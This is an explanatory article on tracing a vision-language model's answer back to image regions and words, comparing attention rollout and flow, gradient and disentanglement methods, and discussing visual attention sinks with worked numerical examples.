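# Tracing one output of a multimodal model to its inputs with attention, gradients and disentanglement

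## What does it mean to trace one output back to the inputs?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text and returns an answer, usually to a question about the image. Attribution methods score each image region and each word by how much it contributed to one particular answer. Researchers use these scores to check whether the model based its answer on evidence relevant to the question. Of the three common families of methods, one combines the model's internal attention weights, another differentiates its output with respect to the input, and the third splits the output into parts that come from the image, the text, and the two together.

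In *DIME*, Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022) gave LXMERT, a vision-language model from 2019, a photograph of a glass table, a glass bottle and a wine glass, and asked "What is the table made of?" It correctly answered "glass", but it could have reached that answer in several ways. The tabletop supports the answer, and so does the bottle, though it is irrelevant to the question. The question itself also narrows the possible answers, since tables come in few materials and training on many such questions teaches a network which answers are common. A general-purpose attribution method highlighted both the table and the bottle, while the part that Lyu and colleagues' method attributed to the image and question jointly covered only the table.

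A correct answer does not show which route the model took, because these models often answer correctly without an image. Tan and Bansal (2019) compared their model, LXMERT, with a system that received only the question. On VQA, a standard collection of questions about photographs, the question-only system scored 44.3% and LXMERT scored 72.5%. On questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, such as the table question, the scores were 27.6% and 63.1%.

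Much larger models can also answer many questions without the image. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that were then at the frontier, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six image and video benchmarks with the visual input removed. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of questions correctly without the image, across ten subject domains. Adding the image raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point in one domain and by 77 in another, so a benchmark average is a poor guide to how much the image matters for any single question.

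Asking the model for its reasons does not help much either. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. A written explanation is also an output, so it would need tracing too.

### How an image and a question become one score

The models discussed here are transformers, networks that work on a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers. A tokenizer cuts the question into words or word pieces, and the model looks up a vector for each. ViLT, an early model described in the 2021 paper *ViLT*, cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers. It then adds to every token one vector that marks its position and another that marks whether it comes from the image or the text. LXMERT first runs an object detector and keeps 36 detected objects per image, so each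 image token stands for an object, such as a bottle or a table, with the coordinates of its bounding box. Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model from Alibaba, turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 784 tokens according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), or one token per 32-by-32-pixel square.

At first each token holds information about itself only. Attention mixes them. From every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a learned linear transformation of the token's vector. It multiplies the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, which yields a matching score for every pair. Softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, converts the scores into attention weights. The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting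 Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, write this as

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key vector, A is the matrix of attention weights and O is the result. Suppose the token for the word "table" has matching scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the tabletop, the bottle and the wall behind them. Softmax turns these into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the "table" token receives a blend of the three value vectors in those proportions.

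Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned transformations. ViLT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A residual connection adds the blend to the token's existing vector, so the old content is kept along with the new, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. By the eighth layer, the token at the tabletop's position also contains information about the bottle and the question, so the attention weights of any one layer are hard to relate to the original input.

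In its last step, LXMERT computes one logit for each candidate answer from the vector of a single classification token added before the question. In pre-training there were 9,500 candidate answers. A logit is a raw score that can take any value, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

The gradient of the "glass" logit with respect to the input is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input value. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole list, so gradients take little compute even for an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

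### Where image and text meet

How easily one can trace an output to its inputs depends on where the architecture lets the image and text mix. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) calls models "single-stream" if they join image and text tokens into one sequence. ViLT is one such model. In these models, each head in each layer has one attention matrix that covers word-to-word, word-to-patch and patch-to-patch pairs, and any token can draw on any other from the first layer.

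Dual-stream models keep text and image inputs in separate lists. LXMERT passes the words through nine layers of their own and the detected objects through five, then sends both through five cross-modality layers. These layers exchange information by cross-attention, in which the queries come from one modality and the keys and values come from the other. The word "table" can take in content from the objects, and in a parallel step the objects take in content from the words. Each cross-modality layer also runs self-attention within each modality, so there are four kinds of attention matrix (text to image, image to text, text to text, and image to image), and an attribution method needs a rule for combining them.

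Most recent vision-language models write text instead of picking an answer from a list. In Qwen3-VL (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), an image encoder extracts visual features, a small network merges each 2-by-2 block of features into one token, and a language model receives those tokens in the same sequence as the text tokens. It then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from logits over its whole vocabulary. Such language models are usually causal, meaning that a token can draw only on those before it. If the image comes before the question, the image tokens inside the language model contain no information from the question, and the two are combined only in the text tokens that follow.

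Some design details of these generators make tracing harder. Besides taking image tokens at the input, Qwen3-VL adds features from three depths of the image encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, so a method that follows only the input tokens misses some of the image information. The later Qwen3.5 uses three linear-attention layers for every full attention layer, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) and Qwen's model card. Linear attention keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of a separate softmax weight for every pair, so only 8 of the 32 layers in the 9-billion-parameter version have attention weights that can be read off in the usual way. Other models, including Fuyu, SOLO and EVEv2 according to *NeoMME* (2026), have no separate image encoder and feed patches straight to the language model. For attribution, these resemble the old single-stream models,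 except that they generate text.

### What to settle before scoring anything

An attribution is a set of scores that mean little without a choice of which output to explain, which units to score and what counts as the absence of a unit. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method depends on such choices, often unstated, and that many disagreements between methods come from different choices rather than errors.

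The output to trace is usually the logit of the answer the model gave. The logit is a better choice than the probability, which may barely change when evidence is removed. If the only possible answers are glass, with a logit of 6, and wood, with a logit of 1, glass has a probability of 99.3%. Removing evidence that lowers the glass logit to 5 still leaves a probability of 98.2%, so a method that explained the probability would assign little importance to that evidence. The probability of glass also changes whenever the wood logit changes, even if the glass logit stays the same.

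One can also explain the difference between two logits, to see why the model answered "glass" and not "wood". The scores may then be quite different. The words "made of" presumably raise the logits of "glass", "wood" and "metal" together, so they would get credit for the "glass" logit but very little for the difference between the "glass" and "wood" logits.

An output can be traced to pixels, patches, detected objects, words or an entire modality. Sometimes the architecture determines the unit. LXMERT's image tokens are boxes, for example, and a box around a table will often include the bottle standing on it, so a high score for the table's box could be due to the bottle. If the units are very small, such as 784 patches, a network can recognise a table without any particular one, so removing them one at a time may suggest that none of them matters.

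The hardest of these decisions seems to be how to represent absence. To find out what the tabletop contributed, we have to compare the output with a case in which the tabletop is missing, but a photograph has no natural blank value. The substitute is called the reference input, or often the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the common candidates: all zeros, the average of the data, a random sample from the training set, or something built for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of the image.

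Their example shows that the credit each input receives depends on the choice of reference, even when the model and its output stay the same. If a model computes x₁·x₂ and both inputs are 1, the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, each input receives ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first input has not changed, so the second receives the full 1.

Asadi and colleagues asked current vision-language models questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models described an image anyway, without any sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* treats such answers as imputation, in which the network fills the gap with the image that its training data make most likely for that question. If this account is right, the output without an image reflects a typical image rather than zero evidence, and subtracting it gives the photograph's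 contribution relative to that typical image. The prompt's wording also affects the output without an image. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when it didn't mention the missing image.

LXMERT is easier to handle here because Tan and Bansal trained it on inputs in which some objects' features were all zero. During pre-training, they set the features of each detected object to zero with a probability of 0.15.

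### Faithfulness, plausibility and two tests

Suppose a method produces a saliency map, a heat map of the scores laid over the photograph, that is bright over the tabletop and dark everywhere else. Plausibility is how well an attribution matches what a person would point to, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the model used. This map is plausible, but if LXMERT got "glass" from the bottle, it is unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the bottle, and many people would mistake that for a fault in the method.

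Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021), in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, warn that the usual attention maps do not show whether a model used the correct region, and that models and people focus on different parts of an image. An explanation's agreement with human annotators is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful to the model. Attention-based techniques were nevertheless the most common way to explain multimodal models in the studies Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, which were published between January 2020 and January 2024. They found that the evaluation of those explanations was largely unsystematic.

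A more direct check is to change the input and run the model again. The deletion test replaces input elements with their reference values, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output after each step. If the scores identified the elements that the model used, the output should fall sharply early on, and the area under the output curve should be small. The insertion test starts with the reference input and restores the elements in the same order, so a good attribution should make the output rise early and the area large. Sarpong and Commey credit both tests to Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed them along with an attribution method based on random masks. Both tests require a definition of what counts as absent, and they may give the model partly erased images unlike anything in its training data.

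### A model small enough to work by hand

For a real network nobody knows the correct attribution in advance. For a function with two inputs, one can write everything down. Let v be 1 if the image evidence is present (the glass tabletop is visible) and 0 if it is not. Let t be 1 if the text evidence is present (the question asks about the table's material) and 0 if it is not. Let the logit for "glass" be

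f(v,t) = 2v + t + 3vt

The picture adds 2v and the question adds t, each regardless of the other. The term 3vt is nonzero only when both are present, as when a question about a table's material comes with a picture of a glass table. The function has four possible values.

| Image evidence v | Text evidence t | Logit f(v,t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

The simplest attribution method, occlusion, scores each input by how much the output falls when that input is removed. In Sarpong and Commey's general formula, the score is the output for the full input minus the output with one part replaced by a reference value. With both inputs present, the logit is 6. Deleting the image evidence reduces it to f(0,1) = 1, so the image scores 5. Deleting the text evidence reduces it to f(1,0) = 2, so the text scores 4.

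These two losses sum to 9, although the output is only 6. The extra 3 comes from the joint term, 3vt. Deleting either v or t removes this term, so both losses include it and the sum counts it twice. Starting with no inputs and adding each input alone gives a sum that is too low. The image adds 2 and the text adds 1, for a total of 3, which omits the joint term.

The score of 5 correctly measures how much the output would drop without the image, but it is not the image's share of the output. Scores that can serve as shares sum to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the reference input, here 6 − 0, a property that Sarpong and Commey call completeness. A complete method must divide the 3 between image and text by some rule, and the formula for f gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

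Deletion scores can also be too low. If either the tabletop or the bottle is enough on its own to produce "glass", removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the answer depends entirely on the two of them.

In the small model, removing the image first takes the logit from 6 to 1 to 0, while removing the text first takes it from 6 to 2 to 0. The logit drops faster when the image is removed first, so an attribution that ranks the image above the text does better on the deletion test. It also does better on the insertion test, where adding the image first takes the logit from 0 to 2 to 6 and adding the text first takes it from 0 to 1 to 6. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so scores of 5 and 4 do exactly as well as scores of 5 and 1.

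The families of methods are meant to measure different things about such a model. Merging attention weights estimates how much of each input token the layers pass along to the token that produces the answer. This depends on the particular network and not only on the function it computes, because the formula for f contains no attention weights and two networks could compute the same f with different ones. Gradient methods estimate how the logit would respond if v or t changed slightly. Versions that use a reference input instead estimate how the logit builds up between that input and the actual one. Disentanglement estimates how much of the 6 a sum of separate image and text functions could account for, and how much arises only from combining this image with this question.

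## How are attention weights merged into one score per input?

Each row of an attention matrix holds one token's attention weights on every token, including itself, so it is already a list of scores. In a single-stream model that answers from a classification token, the simplest attribution method is to take that token's row in the last layer and overlay the weights on the image as a heat map, called a raw attention map.

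By the last layer, however, each token's vector already contains information from other tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer text-only transformer. They took the gradient of each token's vector with respect to every input word and converted the sizes of these gradients into shares. The word at a token's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, for 30% of tokens, some other word had a larger share than the token's own word.

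Each position's vector does keep some information about its input word, though. A learned linear map could still identify the right input word from the last layer's vectors for 93% of tokens, so a heat map drawn by position has some meaning.

### Averaging heads and layers

ViLT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices for one input. Most merging methods start by averaging the heads within each layer. Each row of the averaged matrix still sums to 1. If one head gives the tabletop a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it 0.01 each, the average is about 0.08. Chefer and colleagues argue that a plain average distorts the result because heads differ in importance.

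The crudest way to merge the layers is to average them too. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) does this to see where a vision-language model attends, after zeroing attention to the beginning-of-sequence token. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages over heads and then layers to find what share of attention goes to the image, the prompt and the words generated so far. Averaging gives a fair summary of where the attention went, but it is weaker as an attribution because it treats a position as the same thing in every layer. Brunner and colleagues criticise such sums for that reason.

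### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of following the mixing back to the input. The simpler one, attention rollout, rests on a stripped-down picture of a layer. Let V hold the tokens' vectors and W the head-averaged attention matrix. With the residual connection, the output is V + WV, or (W + I)V, where the identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W + I sum to 2, and halving them gives

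Â = ½W + ½I

In this picture half of a token's new content comes from attention and half from what it already held. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all L layers,

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

and the output token's row of R is the attribution. Each score in that row is a sum over paths. A path leads from the output token down to one input token, one layer at a time, and its value is the product of the weights along it.

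A case with two tokens and two layers shows the arithmetic. An answer token attends to an image token with weight 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, and gives the rest of its attention to itself. The image token attends only to itself. After averaging with the identity, the answer token's weights on itself and on the image token are 0.7 and 0.3 in layer 1, and 0.9 and 0.1 in layer 2. The image token keeps a weight of 1 on itself. Two paths lead from the answer to the image:

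- The answer token keeps its own content in layer 2 (0.9), having taken in the image in layer 1 (0.3), which gives 0.27.
- The answer token takes in the image in layer 2 (0.1), and the image token had kept its own content in layer 1 (1), which gives 0.10.

Rollout therefore gives the image token 0.37 and the answer token's own input 0.63. The last layer's weights alone give the image 0.2, because they don't include the image information that the answer token received one layer earlier.

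The identity step matters a great deal here, since multiplying the raw matrices without it would give 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. Giving the old vector and the attention blend half the weight each is a convention, because nothing in a trained network forces them to count equally. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note that rollout also leaves out the transformations that produce the values and the layer's output, normalisation, and the feed-forward networks. They use rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads and decline to call it a faithful attribution.

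Depth also changes the scores. In the example, each layer multiplies the answer token's own share by 1 − w/2, where w is its weight on the image. Adding 28 more layers with a weight of 0.2 each raises the image's score from 0.37 to 0.97, because any share that reaches the image token stays there. The same is true of the first token in a causal language model, which can attend only to itself. Abnar and Zuidema therefore warn that rollout favours early tokens in such models unless one corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to.

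Multiplication also tends to make the rows of R alike. Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. They compared the rows of R, averaged over the test set, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The largest difference between two rows was 0.17 with 3 layers and 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy hardly changed. When rows are that similar, the inputs get nearly the same scores whichever output token one chooses to explain.

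### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, uses the same graph of tokens and layers but treats each attention weight as the capacity of an edge. It computes the largest flow that can run from the output token to one input token when no edge carries more than its weight and everything that enters an intermediate node also leaves it. The smallest weight on a path therefore limits how much the path can carry, whereas rollout multiplies all the weights along it.

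In the two-layer case, the path through the answer token can carry 0.3, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.3, and the path through the image token can carry 0.1. The image token's flow is therefore 0.4, slightly above its rollout score. The answer token's own input gets 0.7 by the same method. The two flows add up to 1.1 because the algorithm computes each one separately, with the network's full capacity available. Flow values therefore can't serve as shares, unlike the rollout scores of 0.37 and 0.63. Flow is never lower than rollout, because the amounts that rollout sends along the edges never exceed the capacities.

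Rollout treats an attention weight as the exact proportion of content that passes, while flow treats it as an upper limit and assumes that the network uses as much of that limit as it can. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout concentrates its scores on fewer tokens and flow spreads them over a set of tokens. They preferred flow's looser interpretation because they considered exact proportions of little use when the layer is so simplified.

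Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that flows are Shapley values, at least within a layer. The Shapley value, from game theory, credits each player with the average of what they add to every possible group of other players. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommended flow because Shapley values have attractive properties.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) reply in *Generalized Attention Flow* that a maximum flow to several inputs at once often has many solutions, so it does not define a single value for each input. In the two-layer case, if 1 unit leaves the answer token for both inputs together, the 0.9 that passes through the answer token in layer 1 can split into 0.7 and 0.2 or into 0.6 and 0.3. The image can therefore receive anything from 0.3 to 0.4 while the total stays the same. They add a penalty term that selects one solution.

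Even where the proof holds, it may be of little use. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends the method to text generators, defines the value of a group of tokens as the sum of its members' flows. Each token's Shapley value is then just its own flow, a correspondence the paper itself calls trivial. The model's answer isn't used to calculate these values, so they don't measure how the answer would change if a token were missing.

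The more practical objection to flow is that it takes far more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a bound of O(d·n²) for rollout and O(d²·n⁴) for flow. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. With 12 layers and 800 tokens, about what one image needs in a current model, the bound for flow is nearly 8 million times that for rollout. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their comparisons because it was too slow to run at scale.

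### How well do the merged scores do?

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small text transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads, which they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. The model was right 96% of the time. To get importance scores to compare with, they replaced each word in turn by an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these scores and the attention scores of the classification token, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The averages over 2,000 test sentences were:

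| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, merging raises the correlation from 0.29 to about 0.7. But raw attention in the first layer reaches 0.69 without merging, presumably because each position still holds only its own word there. The experiment clearly shows that the upper layers' raw weights are a bad guide, but it is much weaker evidence that rollout or flow is needed to do better. Against input gradients, the last-layer correlations were closer together, at 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

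The result did not carry over to a larger, pretrained model. On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, no method's correlation with input gradients exceeded 0.14 at any layer that Abnar and Zuidema reported. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They used only 100 sentences, and the spread between sentences was about 0.2, so these differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Gradients are not ground truth either, so a low correlation could reflect errors in the gradients or in the attention-based scores. The low correlations do suggest that the 0.7 was partly due to a small model and a task in which one word usually determines the answer.

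Later tests of rollout and attention flow gave mixed results. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the highest-scoring tokens, from 10% up to 90% of each text, on five text-classification datasets and measured the average fall in the predicted label's probability. Rollout produced a smaller fall than raw attention on four of the five datasets (0.260 against 0.383 on Yelp reviews), so it was worse at finding the words that mattered. Their version of attention flow did better than raw attention on four of the five. Chefer and colleagues ran a similar test on ViT, an image classifier, and found that rollout did better than raw attention. When they removed image patches in order of score, the area under the accuracy curve was 20.05 with rollout and 23.99 with raw attention, where lower is better.

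### When image and text have separate streams

In a single-stream model such as ViLT, rollout needs no changes. The output token's row of R covers both words and image patches, so one can compare the modalities by summing the scores for each.

This method does not work for cross-attention. Suppose LXMERT receives 20 text tokens and 36 detected objects. The matrix of attention from words to objects has 20 rows and 36 columns, so one cannot average it with an identity matrix or multiply it by the next layer's word-to-object matrix. Chefer and colleagues therefore keep a running map for each of the four kinds of attention. The two maps within a modality start as identity matrices, because every token initially contains only its own information, and the two between modalities start at zero.

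The maps then need a rule for combining them. To have a version of rollout to compare with their own method, Chefer and colleagues used

R_ti = R_ttᵀ · A_ti · R_ii

where R_tt and R_ii are the rollouts of the self-attention layers in each stream and A_ti is the last matrix through which text draws on the image. The classification token belongs to the text stream, so its row of R_ti gives one score per object. Only the last of LXMERT's five exchanges enters the formula, however, and whatever the words took from the objects in the first four drops out.

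Ordinary rollout can produce a fuller merge if all 56 tokens go into one list, with zeros wherever a step allows no attention. In the matrix for a cross-attention step, each diagonal block is half an identity matrix, and each of the other two blocks is half a cross-attention matrix. A self-attention step fills only the diagonal blocks. Every row sums to 1, and the matrices multiply as before. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* does the equivalent for flow by adding cross-attention weights to the network as extra edges.

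The last-exchange version of rollout did badly when Chefer and colleagues tested it on DETR, an object detector whose output tokens draw on the image through cross-attention. They turned each method's scores for a detected object into an outline of that object, across 5,000 photographs. Rollout's outlines had an average precision of 0.1 out of 100, against 5.6 for the last layer's raw attention and 13.1 for their own rules, which weight attention by gradients. Since rollout had beaten raw attention on ViT, the makeshift rule for cross-attention is a likely cause, though the ViT test also differed in that it deleted patches instead of drawing outlines.

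### What people use it for now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers often used merged attention to find a place in an image or video that another program then outlines or enlarges. Han, Hyun and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation*, ask a vision-language model which object in a video a description refers to, and read the last token's rollout row over the image tokens. They found plain rollout too noisy to use directly, partly because some regions draw attention regardless of the question. So they give more weight to heads that attend strongly to some image token, and subtract a second map obtained by asking about the background. A segmentation model then uses the cleaned map to decide where to draw outlines, and the combination beat earlier training-free methods. *SteerSeg* (2026) likewise reads a response token's rollout row,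 once for 16 frames taken separately and once for 8 frames together.

These systems succeed when their outlines match objects that people have marked, which is a test of plausibility and not of faithfulness.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies rollout only within the image encoder of Gemma 3, Google's open model, to show which image regions contribute to each of the 256 image tokens that the language model receives. These maps help interpret the tokens, but they can't explain an answer because the rollout stops before the model processes the question.

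*Look Where It Matters* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses rollout inside a robot's control loop. The model proposes several sequences of movements. If they disagree too much, as they do at about 30% of planning steps, the system computes a rollout from the movement tokens to the image tokens, crops the region that stands out most from its surroundings and encodes it again at higher resolution. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 94.2% to 98.4%, but most of that gain came from a separate change. Adding extra tokens that keep global information out of the image patches raised the average to 97.2% by itself. The model's attention is also trained to fall on the relevant region, so its rollout maps are partly a product of that training and are weak evidence of how well rollout would explain a model trained without it.

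## Why can an input receive much attention and matter little?

Rollout and flow combine attention weights across layers, relying on those weights to be accurate. If a large weight does not mean a large contribution, the combined scores carry the same error. In 2019, researchers debated whether large weights do indicate large contributions, mostly in text classifiers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

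The networks in that dispute were simpler than transformers. Most of them processed the words of a text in order with a recurrent network, then predicted a label from one attention-weighted average of the word vectors. Each word therefore had a single weight, which looked like a measure of its influence on the label.

Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), tested in two ways whether attention weights show which inputs matter. They compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output after leaving out one word at a time, and often found only a weak correlation. They then kept the trained network fixed and searched for weights as different as possible from the learned ones that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them.

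In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set some of the attention weights in trained classifiers to zero and recorded how the decision changed. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but ranking the weights by gradients often predicted those effects better than ranking them by size. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights separately for each input, while a real network computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. They therefore trained whole networks to give the original predictions with different attention. They also froze the weights from various networks and gave them to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. The originally learned weights helped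 this classifier more than the alternative ones did, so they held information about which words matter for the task. On some datasets, though, a network with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned attention, so the weights can explain little there.

Attention weights carry some information about an input's importance, but they do not measure it. Different weights can produce the same prediction. For instance, if two tokens have the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other does not change the attention output. This doesn't show that the network ignored its original weights, but it does mean that the weights alone cannot determine how much each input contributed.

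Brunner and colleagues showed that a transformer's attention weights can change without changing a head's output when the input has more tokens than the head's vectors have dimensions. In ViLT, each head produces 64 numbers per token (768 divided among 12 heads). With 200 patches and 20 words, 220 weights determine those 64 numbers and must also sum to 1. That gives 65 equations for 220 unknowns, so the weights can shift slightly in at least 155 independent directions without changing the head's output.

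A small attention weight can also mislead, because the input may still matter a lot. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) compares such an input to a pinch of salt, which is a small part of a dish but strongly affects its taste. Partly for this reason, the paper rejects attention as a basis for measuring how much a vision-language model relies on each modality. A footnote allows that high attention may arguably indicate a contribution, but that inference is also unreliable.

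### A weight multiplies a value

Since a head adds up value vectors multiplied by their weights, the size of one token's contribution depends on both factors, and an attention map shows only the weight. Suppose the word "table" attends to three patches of the photograph with these invented numbers:

| Image patch | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
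| Wall | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Tabletop | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Bottle | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The wall is by far the brightest patch on an attention map, but the tabletop adds almost six times as much to the word's vector.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the product in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Their score for token j's contribution to token i is

‖α_ij · f(x_j)‖

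where α_ij is the attention weight, f(x_j) is the value vector after the head's output transformation, and the bars stand for length. In BERT, earlier studies had found heads that put much of their attention on special tokens such as the separator between sentences. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors of those tokens were short, so most of this attention added little.

Length ignores direction, however. If one token pushes a vector to the right and another pushes it to the left, the two partly cancel, and both still get positive scores. ALTI, a method that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), addresses this by comparing each contribution with the total. It writes the output of the attention step, y, as a sum of one vector T_j per input token, including what the residual connection carries over,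 and scores each token by

c_j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T_j‖)

with length measured as the sum of absolute values. The scores are then divided by their sum.

Three tokens contribute (4, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) to an output y, which is their sum, (3, 1). With length measured as the sum of absolute values, the contributions' lengths alone give shares of 67%, 17% and 17%. ALTI instead scores each contribution by how much the length of y falls without it, and counts any increase as 0. The length of y is 4. Removing the first contribution leaves a length of 2, removing the second leaves 5, and removing the third leaves 3, so the ALTI scores are 2, 0 and 1. The second token gets no credit because its contribution makes y shorter, while the third gets a third of the credit.

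ALTI then multiplies its matrices across layers, as rollout does. It calculates how much the residual connection contributes, so it doesn't need rollout's assumption that a token's existing content and attention count equally. But it still measures the effect on a token's vector, not on the answer. A large contribution in a direction that later layers don't use would score highly without changing the output.

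### Visual attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little to the output. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found such tokens among the image patches of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model whose language part derives from Meta's Llama 2. They mapped the attention from individual words to the image. In one photograph, the maps for "knife" and "cup" highlighted the same few patches, which were unrelated to either object. Within an image, the same patches stood out for every word in the question and the answer.

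Since the patches didn't depend on the word, Kang and colleagues looked for a cause in the patches' own vectors. In this model a token's vector has 4,096 numbers. For the irrelevant patches, the numbers in positions 1415 and 2533 were extremely large, and for the relevant patches they were not. The same two positions are extreme in the beginning-of-sequence token, a well-known sink in language models. Kang and colleagues turned this into a test:

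φ(x) = max( |x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃| ) / √( (x₁² + … + x_D²) / D )

The denominator is the typical size of a number in the vector, which has D = 4,096 numbers. A patch counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. At that value, one number accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length, compared with an average of 0.02%. On 100 questions, the φ values of the high-attention patches fell into two clearly separate groups. The positions depend on the underlying language model, so the test needs different ones for other models, such as 458 and 2570 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

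To find out whether the sinks matter, Kang and colleagues blocked all attention from text tokens to them and ran POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped considerably when they instead blocked the same number of randomly chosen patches. They also computed the length of each contribution, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed, and found it much smaller for sinks than for other patches, despite the sinks' high attention weights.

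The comparison with random patches is imperfect. Kang and colleagues point out that they drew new random patches at every layer, whereas the sinks stay largely the same from layer to layer. With eight patches per layer, 32 layers and 576 patches in total, random masking would affect about 200 different patches in at least one layer. They also note that forcing weights to zero puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. The drop from random masking may therefore overstate how much an ordinary patch matters, but the result for the sinks doesn't depend on that comparison.

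*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a different experiment, which removed the sinks from the same model's input entirely. The average score over several groups of benchmarks stayed at 52.7. Scores rose from 54.0 to 54.4 on vision-centred tasks and from 61.1 to 61.3 on tests of whether the model invents objects. Most of the attention the sinks had received moved to sinks in the system prompt's text, which may be why the scores changed so little.

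Even when a sink's content is dispensable, the sink can matter because it absorbs attention that would otherwise bring in content from elsewhere. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on sinks, including text sinks, to the other image patches. Doing this in heads that already focused on image content raised accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried.

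### Where the sinks come from

The usual explanation is that softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to for a given token must still distribute all its attention. If the head puts most of that attention on a token with a tiny value vector, it adds almost nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats this as one of several compatible explanations.

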